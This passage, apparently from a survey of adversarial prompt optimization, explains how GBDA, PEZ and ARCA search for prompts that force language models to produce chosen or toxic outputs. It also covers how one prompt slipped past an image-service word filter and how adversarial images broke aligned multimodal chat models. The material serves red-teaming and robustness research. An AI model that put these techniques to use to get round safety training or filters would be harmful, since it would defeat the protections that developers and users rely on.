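$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(\tilde{\pi}) + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\text{NLL}(\tilde{\pi}) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,\rho(x, \tilde{\pi})\,\big] .$$

The attack loss $\ell$ reaches zero once the classifier's score for some wrong label exceeds its score for the correct one by a set margin. NLL is the negative log probability of the text under a language model and penalizes poor fluency. The last term, $\rho$, penalizes changes in meaning using BERTScore, which matches each token of the original text $x$ with the most similar token of the new one by comparing vectors that depend on context. The constants $\lambda_{\text{lm}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ weight the two penalties. Without the fluency penalty, one altered news item contained the non-word *accessrage*. Adding the penalty led to changes that were real words,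 such as *Barcelona* in place of *Turkey*.

After 100 steps, GBDA draws up to 100 real texts from the table and tries them on the classifier, stopping when one succeeds. Khashabi and colleagues point out that searching over word probabilities has the same weakness as searching over embeddings, because a blend of tokens is another vector. The final draws partly protect GBDA from this, since an attack counts only if it succeeds with real tokens.

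### What GBDA achieved

Guo and colleagues attacked classifiers built on GPT-2, BERT and XLM (a multilingual model), with 1,000 texts for each task. On AG's News, BERT's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 2.5% and GPT-2's from 94.8% to 6.6%. Accuracy also fell below 10% in nearly all the other cases. An attack took about 20 seconds.

The altered texts usually stayed close to the originals by an automatic measure of similarity, but this doesn't guarantee that the correct label stayed the same. In one of the paper's examples, from the sentence-pair dataset MNLI, the premise is that pesticide levels should not exceed official limits "where available", and the hypothesis is that there is *no* assigned limit for water. GBDA changed *no* to *varying*, and the model's label changed from contradiction to entailment, which is arguably the right label for the new text.

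The table can also produce texts for attacking a different model. Guo and colleagues optimized it on GPT-2, then tried up to 1,000 draws on BERT, using only the labels that BERT returned. This cut BERT's accuracy on AG's News to 8.8%, with an average of 107 queries. BERT-Attack, which needs BERT's probabilities but no gradients, reached 10.6% with 213 queries. However, GBDA had the advantage of white-box access to a GPT-2 classifier trained for the same task. Its texts were also less similar to the originals than in the direct attack on BERT (0.69 versus 0.82, where 1 means identical).

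GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them, and its table for a 43-token news item holds more than two million numbers, although the attack may change only a few words. In tests on GPT-2 classifiers, Sadrizadeh and colleagues' projection method reduced accuracy further than GBDA did, both on AG's News (to 0.4% against 6.6%) and on Yelp reviews (to 1.8% against 2.9%). Its texts were somewhat less similar to the originals, so part of the difference may come from allowing larger changes. Still, projection can evidently compete with GBDA once it no longer gets stuck.

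The Gumbel Attack of Yang and colleagues had used the same relaxation in 2018. It trains neural networks on a whole dataset to choose which words to change and what to replace them with, so attacking a new text takes very little computation. GBDA instead fits a new table to each text, without training a network.

### PEZ: storing one prompt and testing another

Wen and colleagues wanted prompts made of real tokens that were as easy to optimize as soft prompts. Their method, PEZ (short for "hard prompts made easy"), stores a continuous vector for each position but never runs the model on it. It starts from the embeddings of random tokens, $P$, and repeats three steps:

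1. Find the nearest token embedding to each stored vector. Call the result $P' = \text{Proj}(P)$.
2. Run the model on a batch of data with the prompt $P'$, and compute the gradient of the loss at $P'$.
3. Apply this gradient to the stored vectors: $P \leftarrow P - \gamma\,\nabla_{P'}\mathcal{L}$, where $\gamma$ is the step size.

PEZ computes every gradient at a prompt that a person could type, and the stored vectors accumulate these gradients. At the end, PEZ projects the vectors to tokens once more and returns the tokens.

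The idea comes from work on neural networks whose weights can take only a few values, such as −1 and +1, which saves memory and computation. Suppose a weight is 1 and each training step would lower it by 0.1. If the program rounds after every step, 0.9 becomes 1 again and the weight never changes. BinaryConnect, a method from 2015, instead stores the unrounded weight and rounds only the copy that the network uses. After 11 steps the stored weight is −0.1, and the copy switches to −1. According to Wen and colleagues, methods of this kind consistently produced more accurate networks than rounding after every step. PEZ does the same with embeddings, rounding each one to the embedding of the nearest token.

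In the *film* and *lamp* example, suppose these are the only two tokens and the data don't change between steps. The slopes at *film* are 2 and −1, so a step of size 0.1 adds (−0.2, 0.1) to the stored vector.

| Step | Stored vector in PEZ | Distance to *film* | Distance to *lamp* | Token in PEZ | Token if projected after every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.0, 0.2) | 0 | 1.66 | *film* | *film* |
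| 1 | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.22 | 1.43 | *film* | *film* |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.45 | 1.21 | *film* | *film* |
| 3 | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.98 | *film* | *film* |
| 4 | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.89 | 0.76 | *lamp* | *film* |

Projecting after every step resets the vector to (1.0, 0.2), so the search never gets past (0.8, 0.3). PEZ reaches *lamp* on the fourth step. With a step size of 0.01, it would still reach *lamp*, but it would need 38 steps.

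PEZ switches to *lamp* without first checking that it lowers the loss. It computes the next gradient at *lamp*, and if the loss there is high, later steps may move the vector back. Each step needs only one forward and one backward pass and can change every position at once, whereas AutoPrompt tests a whole set of candidates to change one token.

The step sizes Wen and colleagues tried also reflect the difference. On text tasks, they tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for PEZ, but 1, 3 and 10 for methods that project after every step. They found that the best step sizes for those methods depended heavily on the model.

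### Prompts for images

The first application was to find a prompt that describes a picture. CLIP turns texts and images into vectors, and gives similar vectors to a text and an image that match. Wen and colleagues used PEZ to find eight tokens whose vector was as similar as possible to that of a target image. They gave these tokens to Stable Diffusion, an image generator that shares CLIP's text encoder, and used a larger CLIP model to score how closely the new image resembled the target.

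The main comparison was with CLIP Interrogator, which writes a caption with a separate model and then adds phrases from a bank of more than 100,000 until the prompt has about 77 tokens. The table gives average scores for 100 images from each dataset, and higher scores are better.

| Method | Tokens | LAION (web images) | MS COCO (photographs) | Celeb-A (celebrity portraits) | Lexica.art (AI-made art) |
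|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
| Projected gradient steps | 8 | 0.689 | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.702 |
| FluentPrompt | 8 | 0.688 | 0.671 | 0.583 | 0.702 |
| Soft prompt | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |

PEZ came close to the Interrogator's scores with about a tenth of the tokens, and it scored higher on portraits. The Interrogator has a large lead on Lexica.art partly because its phrase bank contains most of the phrases used in that dataset. Restricting PEZ to tokens from the bank raised its Lexica.art score to 0.740. The eight-token Interrogator is a weak baseline because the tool is designed to write long prompts.

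PEZ's lead over the methods that project after every step was much smaller, at most 0.019 and usually less than 0.01. So the stored vectors helped only a little on images.

The soft prompts did worst, even though Stable Diffusion and CLIP share a text encoder. Longer prompts had a milder version of the same problem. They matched the target better according to the CLIP model used in the search, but the generated images stopped improving at about 16 tokens. In both cases, more freedom let the search raise the CLIP score in ways that did not improve the generated images.

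The prompts mixed relevant words with gibberish. One for a picture of a campfire under the night sky included *milkyway* and *campfire*. Wen and colleagues also showed that such prompts can get past simple word filters. The image service Midjourney had blocked a word because of a copyright issue with a famous photograph, but PEZ found a prompt that reproduced the picture without using that word.

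### Prompts for text, and transfer

For text classification, Wen and colleagues optimized ten-token prompts on GPT-2 Large and then tested the best five from each method on larger models. The table gives percent accuracy on SST-2. "Template only" means the model received the review and a fixed phrase with a blank, but no optimized tokens.

| Method | GPT-2 Large (used in the search) | GPT-2 XL | T5-LM-XL | OPT-2.7B | OPT-6.7B |
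|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template only | 80.84 | 73.85 | 52.75 | 72.48 | 58.72 |
| Projected gradient steps | 87.56 | 78.19 | 56.01 | 73.69 | 65.28 |
| FluentPrompt | 88.33 | 78.53 | 55.64 | 70.39 | 61.74 |
| PEZ without fluency term | 88.12 | 77.80 | 61.12 | 76.93 | 71.72 |
| PEZ with fluency term | 88.05 | 79.72 | 63.30 | 77.18 | 72.39 |

All the methods did about equally well on GPT-2 Large, but PEZ's prompts transferred better to most of the other models. The largest gain was on OPT-6.7B, where the prompts raised accuracy from 58.72% to 72.39%. Little of this gain comes from readability, since PEZ did almost as well on OPT-6.7B without the fluency term. Each average covers only five prompts, with standard errors of up to almost 4 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. On AG's News with GPT-2 XL, prompts from projected gradient steps scored 63.8%, compared with 59.5%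 for PEZ without the fluency term and 67.6% with it.

Wen and colleagues call the method that takes projected gradient steps "AutoPrompt-SGD", which is misleading because it updates all positions at once and projects the result, without testing candidates as AutoPrompt does. The name comes from Shi and colleagues, who used the noise-free version of FluentPrompt as a baseline and explained how it differs from the original AutoPrompt. Wen and colleagues chose this method because testing candidates takes a lot of computation, and because it did better than AutoPrompt when AutoPrompt was limited to one candidate. But with one candidate AutoPrompt cannot compare alternatives, and Shin and colleagues used 10 to 100. PEZ's results therefore don't show that PEZ beats AutoPrompt.

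PEZ was less accurate than soft prompts, which don't have to correspond to real tokens. On GPT-2 Large, soft prompts scored 93.4% on SST-2 and 92.8% on AG's News, while PEZ with the fluency term scored 88.1% and 76.9%. The gap may exist partly because no ten tokens can match the best soft prompt and partly because PEZ didn't find the best ten tokens, but the experiment can't separate these causes. The gap was smaller when training data were scarce. With two examples per class on AG's News and three tokens placed after the text, PEZ scored 70.9% and soft prompts 74.9%.

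In these experiments, the prompt only had to shift a model's choice among a few labels or describe a picture more closely. Making a language model write one exact sentence is harder. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition in which entrants had to find prompts that made a model produce given sentences. GBDA scored 0.056 and PEZ 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, and both methods also failed against aligned chat models.

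## Can a search choose the prompt and the output together?

Before releasing a language model, a developer may want to know whether any prompt makes it write something unacceptable. The methods described so far need a target, such as a label or an exact phrase, but the developer usually doesn't know which unacceptable phrases the model might produce. ARCA (autoregressive randomized coordinate ascent), which Jones and colleagues introduced in March 2023, can search for the prompt and the phrase together.

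### Starting from a list of replies

He and Glass had looked for such failures in 2018 using outputs they wrote in advance. They started with 200 hostile replies, expanded them to 1,000 with small variations, and searched for an input that would produce each one. Their models were small recurrent networks that reply to one line of dialogue, each trained on telephone conversations, film subtitles, or technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system.

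When such a search fails, either no working input exists or the search missed it. A test on 500 replies that the Ubuntu models had actually given measured how often the search missed. It found a working input for 65% of these replies with one model design and 82.8% with another. It found none for the hostile replies when the Ubuntu models used greedy decoding, which means always writing the most probable next word.

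But dialogue systems often pick words at random according to their probabilities. For more than half of the hostile replies, the search found an input that made the Ubuntu models give the reply a higher average log probability per word than they gave real replies in the test data. Greedy decoding had kept these replies from appearing even though they were likely under the models.

He and Glass first tried a continuous relaxation. Relaxed one-hot vectors produced 63.4% of the ordinary replies, but none of those inputs worked once they were converted to real words. Their final method kept real words in the input at every step, as ARCA does.

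### A score for the prompt and the output

Instead of a list of outputs, ARCA starts from an auditing objective, a function $\phi(x, o)$ that gives a score to a prompt $x$ and an output $o$. It might be high when the prompt is in French and the output in English, since a reader who writes in French probably can't use an English reply. If $f(x)$ is the model's greedy output for the prompt $x$, the problem is

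$$\max_{x,\,o}\; \phi(x, o) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = o .$$

To look for one particular phrase, the auditor can use an objective that is 1 for that phrase and 0 for everything else.

A developer could instead use the same function as a filter on a released model, blocking any output with a high score. Jones and colleagues give several reasons to search before release. A filter also blocks harmless outputs that happen to score high, and it slows the model down. A model that is steering a robot can't simply withhold its next instruction. A search can also reveal a class of failures even if $\phi$ recognizes only some of them, while a filter lets the rest through.

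Searching over prompts alone and scoring the model's output provides little guidance when almost every prompt leads to an ordinary output, because the score hardly changes from one prompt to the next. ARCA can instead put a promising token directly into the output and then look for a prompt that leads to it.

### Replacing the constraint

Greedy decoding picks the largest of many probabilities at each step, so the condition $f(x) = o$ has no useful gradient. Jones and colleagues replace it with a reward for making the output probable:

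$$\max_{x,\,o}\; \phi(x, o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x) .$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the reward. If the whole output has a probability above 0.5, the original condition is guaranteed to hold, because each token in the output must then also have a probability above 0.5.

This guarantee becomes harder to reach as outputs get longer. The geometric mean of the token probabilities must be about 0.79 for a three-token output and about 0.93 for a ten-token output. In practice, Jones and colleagues found that greedy decoding often gave the right output at much lower probabilities.

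When an output's probability is below 0.5, a prompt that raises it isn't always better for greedy decoding. Suppose the output's two tokens have probabilities 0.4 and 0.9, but another token has probability 0.5 in the first position. The output's probability is 0.36, but greedy decoding picks the other token. With a different prompt, the output's tokens might have probabilities 0.3 and 0.4, each higher than any alternative. Greedy decoding then produces the right output, although its probability is only 0.12.

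He and Glass dealt with this by nearly ignoring any word that was already the most probable choice, so that the search worked on the others. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss that adds up the gaps between the most probable token and the wanted one. This loss is 0.1 or more for the first prompt and exactly 0 for the second.

### What the gradient leaves out

ARCA uses coordinate ascent, updating the tokens of the prompt and then those of the output until the model produces the output and $\phi$ is high enough. It ranks and tests candidates much as AutoPrompt does, but the usual estimate fails for output tokens.

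An autoregressive model predicts each output token from the tokens before it, then takes that token as input when predicting the tokens after it. The token's embedding is used only as input, so the gradient with respect to that embedding contains no information about how likely the token was to appear. No output token follows the last one, so the gradient of $\log p(o \mid x)$ with respect to the last token's embedding is exactly zero. A ranking based on this gradient would treat all tokens in the vocabulary as equally probable endings.

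The chain rule of probability separates the two roles. If the search puts token $v$ at position $i$ of an output with $n$ tokens, the log probability is

$$\underbrace{\log p(o_{1:i-1}, v \mid x)}_{\text{up to and including } v} \;+\; \underbrace{\log p(o_{i+1:n} \mid x, o_{1:i-1}, v)}_{\text{everything after } v} .$$

ARCA computes the first part exactly, which takes only one forward pass because the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The second part would take a separate forward pass for each $v$, so ARCA uses a gradient to estimate both this part and $\phi$. It therefore uses the estimate only where the gradient contains information.

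ARCA ranks tokens in the prompt by the gradient estimate alone, because the model doesn't have to predict them and the whole output comes after them.

### Averaging over random tokens

ARCA also changes the estimate itself. HotFlip and AutoPrompt measure the gradient at the current token. ARCA puts $k$ random tokens $v_1, \dots, v_k$ in that position, measures the gradient at each, and averages:

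$$\tilde{s}(v) = e_v^\top \; \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_{e_{v_j}}\, g(v_j) .$$

Here $e_v$ is the embedding of the candidate $v$, and $g$ is the part of the score that needs estimating. The $k$ gradients take only one backward pass if the model processes the random tokens as a batch.

Jones and colleagues conjecture that this helps in two ways. It makes the estimate depend less on a single token. It may also describe the score better over the whole vocabulary, because a first-order approximation gets worse with distance and most candidates are far from the current token. Their experiments don't separate these explanations.

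*GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that a model mishandles, addresses the same weakness by searching only among tokens close to the current one, where the approximation is most accurate. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) keeps the ordinary gradient but tests the next group down the list when none of the top-ranked tokens improves the score.

### Two updates on a harmless target

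Suppose an auditor wants a three-token prompt that the model completes with two tokens, the second of which is *York*. The prompt is currently *She moved to*, and the search is choosing the first output token. The objective $\phi$ is the same for all choices, and $\lambda$ is 1. The estimates leave out a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

| Token | Log probability after the prompt (exact) | Effect on *York* (estimated) | Sum used for ranking | True log probability of both tokens |
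|---|---|---|---|---|
| *the* | −1.6 | −4.0 | −5.6 | −10.8 |
| *New* | −3.0 | +2.5 | −0.5 | −3.4 |
| *Nueva* | −11.5 | +3.5 | −8.0 | −11.6 |

The gradient estimate alone would rank *Nueva* first, because *York* almost always follows *Nueva* in Spanish. But the model hardly ever continues an English sentence with *Nueva*. Adding the exact part puts *New* first, and *New* also ranks first by the true values.

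The output is now *New York*, but its probability is only about 0.035. Greedy decoding would still continue with *the*, which has a probability of 0.20, so the search has to change the prompt. Suppose it is replacing *She* and the candidates are *Yankees*, with embedding (0.8, 0.6), and *Tenants*, with embedding (0.6, −0.8).

| Gradient measured at | Slopes of the score | Estimate for *Yankees* | Estimate for *Tenants* |
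|---|---|---|---|
| *She* (current token) | (0.5, −1.0) | −0.2 | +1.1 |
| *lamp* (random) | (1.0, 1.5) | +1.7 | −0.6 |
| *seven* (random) | (0.5, 0.5) | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| *green* (random) | (0, 1.0) | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| Average of the random tokens | (0.5, 1.0) | +1.0 | −0.5 |

The gradient at *She* favours *Tenants*, while the average favours *Yankees*. If *New York* has a probability of 0.57 after *Yankees moved to*, the search can stop because the probability is above 0.5. A search that used only the gradient at *She* could still find *Yankees*, but only if its candidate set were large enough to include it.

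### Reaching a chosen output

Jones and colleagues first tested ARCA on fixed outputs, using GPT-2 (762 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The targets were toxic online comments, of which 68 were one token long, 332 were two and 592 were three. Prompts had two to eight tokens and could not share any with the output, since otherwise the search might just make the model repeat part of the prompt. Each method had five attempts per target.

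On three-token targets, every method failed more often than it succeeded. Some of these targets may be impossible to produce with any prompt, so Jones and colleagues also calculated a normalized success rate, which counts only the targets that at least one run of one method reached. For GPT-2, this rate averaged 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA. The absolute values depend on which methods were tested, because the rate excludes any target that all three missed, even if a better search could have reached it. Using outputs that the model had already produced, as He and Glass did, would avoid this problem. The comparison between the methods is more informative, since all three were tested on the same targets.

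Another test was to find prompts that the models complete with the name of one of the 100 US senators in office in October 2022. In one version, prompts could contain only lowercase tokens, because many of the unrestricted prompts were lists of capitalized words. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Model | Prompt | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Any tokens | 72 | 58 |
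| GPT-2 | Lowercase only | 55 | 30 |
| GPT-J | Any tokens | 58 | 50 |
| GPT-J | Lowercase only | 41 | 26 |

GBDA never exceeded 5%. Some of the prompts revealed factual mistakes. GPT-2 completed *Oklahoma Senator* with John Cornyn, who represents Texas, and *Florida governor* with Rick Scott, who had left that office.

ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt in both tests comes from averaging, because the output stays fixed and the search updates only prompt tokens, which have no exact part. Both methods tested 32 candidates per update. ARCA computed 32 gradients per update and AutoPrompt only one, but ARCA still finished faster. The lead was larger when the task was harder. On GPT-2, it was 14 points with unrestricted prompts and 25 with lowercase ones.

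Averaging has also helped in attacks on search engines. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), Ben-Tov and Sharif add text to a passage so that a search engine ranks it highly. They removed each component of their method in turn and found that gradient averaging was one of the two most important. Their later software library includes ARCA with its original setting of 32 gradients.

Jones and colleagues call this task "reversing" a language model, but the search only has to find some prompt that works, which is much easier than recovering the one somebody used. A short output usually contains too little information to identify its prompt. Skapars and colleagues tested exact recovery on a small 33-million-parameter model, using random prompts of up to ten tokens. Given 25 tokens of output, ARCA recovered the exact prompt in 1.6% of cases and SODA, the method they designed for this task, in 3.6%.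 When the methods instead received the model's scores for every possible next token, ARCA reached 10.1% and SODA 79.5%.

### Leaving the output open

In the joint search, ARCA had to find a harmless-looking prompt that GPT-2 or GPT-J completes with something toxic, without being given the toxic phrase. The objective scored each token separately, using a classifier's estimate of the probability that it is toxic. A result counted as a success if every prompt token had a toxicity probability below 0.01, at least one output token was above 0.5, and greedy decoding produced the output.

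ARCA found such pairs for both models at every combination of prompt and output length, while AutoPrompt never found one. When the aim was a French or German prompt with an English output, ARCA succeeded less often than on the toxicity task, and AutoPrompt again never succeeded.

Jones and colleagues attribute this difference to the exact part of the score. They did not test ARCA's two changes separately, so the experiment can't rule out a contribution from averaging. But AutoPrompt reached many fixed targets without averaging, so the lack of it is unlikely to explain a success rate of zero. The missing exact part is a much better explanation, because when AutoPrompt ranks tokens for the end of the output, its estimate includes how toxic each token is but not how likely the model is to write it. All of its candidates may therefore be tokens that the model would almost never write after that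 prompt.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AutoPrompt, which Shin and colleagues designed for prompts with known answers. An auditor could instead list many possible outputs and run AutoPrompt on each. That would avoid the problem with the gradient, but every output would need a new search, and most of the outputs might be unreachable.

Choosing the output before the prompt can work well if the outputs come from something better than a fixed list. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained language models to do both steps. The auditor describes the behaviour with a question and an answer, such as "Why do veins appear blue?" and the mistaken answer that the blood in them lacks oxygen. One model proposes a response that gives this answer, and another proposes a prompt that should lead to that response. The method succeeded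 85% of the time in finding false statements of this kind.

Training the second model takes a lot of computation, but it replaces a separate search for every target, and the resulting prompts are readable. To create training data, Li and colleagues gave ordinary prompts to the model under study and recorded its responses, then trained the second model to predict the prompt from the response. Further training rewarded the second model for prompts that made the wanted response more probable. Some versions then learned mainly to ask the model under study to repeat the response, a shortcut that Jones and colleagues had ruled out by banning tokens shared between the prompt and the output. Li and colleagues penalized strategies found in earlier rounds so that later rounds would find others.

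### When the search fools the score

An auditing objective only approximates the behaviour the auditor cares about, and a strong search can exploit the difference. Jones and colleagues first tried scoring the whole text with a neural toxicity classifier, but the search returned text that fooled the classifier without being toxic. They therefore scored tokens one at a time. This is harder to exploit, but it ignores context, so it misses sentences whose words are harmless separately but offensive together.

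The language experiment shows that scores for single tokens can also mislead. Many of the "French" prompts contain *chef*, *tenant*, *latitude* or *affluent*, and many of the "German" ones contain *albeit*, *tore* or *mini*. These are all English words as well. GPT-2 completed *estchef tenant* with *in the city*, a natural continuation of the English word *tenant*. The search satisfied the objective, but probably few of these examples show the model switching languages.

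Many prompts were also gibberish. To get more readable ones, Jones and colleagues added a reward for fluency and held the first few words fixed, such as *She said*. Even without these additions, the prompts for GPT-J were more fluent than those for GPT-2, as measured by the probability GPT-3 assigned them. This may mean a better language model responds more to sensible text, though the comparison covers only two models.

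### Short outputs and partial transfer

ARCA's fixed toxic targets had at most three tokens, and its success rate fell as they got longer. A harmful answer from a chat model may run to several paragraphs. The auditor must also choose the lengths of the prompt and the output in advance. As with He and Glass's hostile replies, a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt produces the target output. Jones and colleagues list such a proof among the tasks their method leaves unsolved.

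ARCA needs gradients, so auditing a model without white-box access depends on transferring prompts found on another model. Jones and colleagues took 100 three-token prompts that made GPT-2 write two-token toxic comments and gave them to GPT-3. GPT-3 produced the identical comment for 4% of them and the same first token for 50%. The researchers judged 21% of its outputs toxic. That figure is hard to interpret because the test did not require the prompts to be harmless. Some of the prompts found for such targets contain insults, and a model may continue an insult with another one even if the search found no weakness that the two models share. The study also did not compare these prompts with ordinary prompts on the same subjects.

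Neither GPT-2 nor GPT-J had refusal training, so ARCA, like the search for universal triggers, did not have to overcome any.

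## Why did these methods fail against aligned chat models?

In June 2023, a month before GCG appeared, Carlini and colleagues ran ARCA and GBDA against Vicuna, a chat model with alignment training. Both methods nearly always failed. Either the training had made the model robust to optimized prompts, or the methods were too weak to find the prompts that would have worked. The researchers spent most of the study trying to determine which explanation was right.

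### Tokens that the attacker can't change

A chat model is an autoregressive language model that continues a text. The chat application turns a conversation into one text by putting a fixed marker before each message, one for the user and another for the model. After the user's latest message, it adds the model's marker, and the model writes its reply from there. Users can type anything inside their messages, but they can't change the markers.

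When Jones and colleagues tested ARCA, the search controlled every token before the output. In a chat, at least the marker that opens the assistant's turn always comes between the trigger and the output.

Many of ARCA's prompts worked as the first half of a phrase. GPT-2 completed *Florida governor* with Rick Scott because names often follow titles. In a chat model, a marker separates the prompt from the reply, so the name would have to open a new reply, and replies more often open with a sentence. Some applications let the user control the last tokens before the model's output, though, and Carlini and colleagues give code completion as an example.

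### Thirty tokens against three models

Each test started from a harmless conversation in the Open Assistant dataset, cut off after a random number of rounds. The target was a toxic phrase of one to three tokens that Jones and colleagues had used. The methods could add up to 30 tokens before or after the user's question, and tried to make the model begin its reply with the phrase. Scoring the whole reply for toxicity instead would have required generating it token by token and computing gradients through every step.

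An attack succeeded if the phrase appeared anywhere in the reply. The table gives success rates in percent, with the study's margins of error.

| Model | Alignment training | ARCA, trigger before question | ARCA, trigger after question | GBDA, trigger before question | GBDA, trigger after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 67 ± 4 | 84 ± 3 | 12 ± 3 | 16 ± 3 |
| LLaMA | None | 2 ± 1 | 61 ± 6 | 1 ± 1 | 10 ± 1 |
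| Vicuna | Instruction tuning | 6 ± 2 | 8 ± 2 | 0 ± 1 | 1 ± 1 |

Carlini and colleagues left out HotFlip and universal triggers because ARCA generalizes them and does better.

The results with the trigger before the question are no evidence that alignment training made Vicuna harder to attack. In that position, ARCA reached only 2% on LLaMA, which had no alignment training, and did slightly better on Vicuna. Placing the trigger after the question instead raised ARCA's result on LLaMA to 61%, with the same kind of target.

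The best evidence that refusal training helped is the gap between 61% and 8% with the trigger after the question, but refusal training may not be the only cause. The study describes LLaMA as trained to chat, but its appendix links to the plain language model. The link for Vicuna leads to StableVicuna, a version trained on human feedback. If the researchers attacked these models, the gap combines the effects of learning to chat and learning to refuse. A chat model opens its replies in a fairly narrow range of ways, which would make any odd opening harder to force, whether or not it is toxic.

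GPT-2 and LLaMA also differ greatly, at 67% and 2%, though neither had alignment training. In the senators test by Jones and colleagues, ARCA also did somewhat worse on GPT-J than on the smaller GPT-2. More capable models may be harder to steer with short triggers, but three or four models are too few to establish this.

The experiment doesn't measure the effect of the marker, because every condition included it. Carlini and colleagues write that the marker makes attacks much less successful than in ARCA's original setting, where they put its success rate on GPT-2 below 40%. Yet in this experiment ARCA did better than that on GPT-2 even with the marker. The longer triggers probably account for much of the difference, and the looser definition of success may too.

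That definition was loose enough to count a few doubtful cases. Vicuna once produced the toxic phrase followed by an explanation that it was joking, and another output included a note that such language was inappropriate.

### Telling a weak search from a robust model

Researchers studying image classifiers had faced the same problem for years, as one defense after another seemed robust until someone tried a stronger attack. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to check whether an attack is too weak. The evaluator alters the defended model so that it is guaranteed to have an adversarial example, then runs the same attack on it. If the attack finds nothing, it is too weak to support any conclusion about the original model.

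The altered model keeps every layer of the original except the last. Its new last layer is trained to separate slightly changed copies of one image from copies changed by the full amount the attacker is allowed. By construction, each fully changed copy fools the model. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defenses failed this check. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of the 11 defenses, and the other two also proved breakable.

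Failing the check doesn't prove that a defense is useless. Zimmermann and colleagues compare such a failure to a flaw in a proof, which leaves the theorem unproved but doesn't refute it.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) used brute force on an unmodified model to find which images were vulnerable. They limited changes to an image to one to six directions, few enough to search on a grid, and ran a gradient attack in the same space. On an undefended classifier, ten runs of the gradient attack found practically all the vulnerable images that any method found. On a classifier with a defense known to disrupt gradients, ten runs found 86% of the vulnerable images that any method found and the grid search found 95%, so the defense was partly making weaknesses harder to find with gradients instead of removing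 them.

### Tests with a known solution

Carlini and colleagues adapted the brute-force version to text. Choosing a toxic phrase first and then looking for a prompt by brute force might have taken forever, so they built their tests in reverse:

1. Take a piece of text from Wikipedia, such as *Barack*.
2. Put different token sequences in front of it and record which token GPT-2 writes next. If there are too many possible sequences to try them all, draw a million at random.
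3. Keep the text if the next token is nearly always the same but not quite. After *Barack* it is almost always *Obama*, but with *The first name [* in front, GPT-2 would probably write a closing bracket.
4. Make the rarest recorded token the target, and ask the method to find any sequence that produces it.

They set the difficulty so that about one sequence in a million produced the target. The trigger had 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, depending on the test. Fixed text separated the trigger from the output, as in the harder placement of the chat experiment.

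A strong enough search would pass every test. The researchers also gave the methods two, five and ten times as many tokens as the known solution had. The table gives the percentage of tests passed.

| Tokens allowed | ARCA | GBDA | Brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number as the known solution | 11.1 | 3.1 | 100 |
| Twice as many | 14.6 | 6.2 | 100 |
| Five times as many | 25.8 | 8.8 | 100 |
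| Ten times as many | 30.6 | 9.5 | 100 |

The researchers kept only targets that brute force had already reached, often after a million forward passes, so its 100% success rate doesn't make it the more efficient method. ARCA missed almost nine out of ten of these known solutions, and more than two-thirds even with ten times the tokens. A failure by ARCA or GBDA is therefore weak evidence that no working prompt exists.

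We can't tell from the pass rates how many working prompts ARCA missed on Vicuna. These targets are tokens that are very unlikely given the fixed text, and they seem to be harder than the toxic phrases. ARCA reached at least 67% of the toxic phrases on the same model, GPT-2.

The tests also used harmless targets, and they ran only on GPT-2 because brute force takes so much computation. Zimmermann and colleagues changed the defended model as little as possible so that the attack would meet the same obstacles, whereas these tests replaced the aligned model with one that had no alignment training. They show that the search misses solutions on an unprotected model, but not that Vicuna has any solutions to miss, so the search could be weak and Vicuna could still be robust.

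### Attacking through a picture

Carlini and colleagues turned to chat models that accept images for evidence that aligned models can be made to misbehave at all. In most of these models, a vision network converts the picture into vectors, and a trained layer maps those into the space of the language model's token embeddings. An attacker who controls the pixels can therefore adjust the language model's input vectors without finding tokens for them. Every step from the pixels to the output probabilities has a gradient, so ordinary gradient descent works.

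The image attack started from random pixels and used the same set of toxic phrases, with Open Assistant prompts as the user's text. It succeeded 100% of the time on all four models: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4, one of them trained with human feedback. Small changes to the starting image were enough. Mini GPT-4 uses Vicuna, with its weights unchanged, as its language model. The text attacks had nearly always failed on Vicuna, but its training evidently did not protect it from every input.

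The effect could also last beyond the opening words. When asked for a nasty letter to a neighbour, Mini GPT-4 normally wrote a polite complaint, but with an adversarial image it wrote several sentences of abuse.

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search would also make aligned models produce harmful output, because the image attacks already did and the existing text searches missed solutions known to exist. GCG confirmed this conjecture the following month.

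At the time, the step from images to text was the weaker part of the argument. Zou and colleagues point out that discrete tokens make the search hard and also leave the attacker with far fewer effective degrees of freedom. Thirty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 amount to about 450 bits of choice, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.2 million. Some vectors that an image can produce may have no equivalent in text. He and Glass had encountered this problem in 2018, when their relaxed inputs produced many of the wanted replies but none of those inputs worked as real words. Vicuna's alignment training had also used only text, so the vectors from an adversarial image may have been unlike anything it covered.

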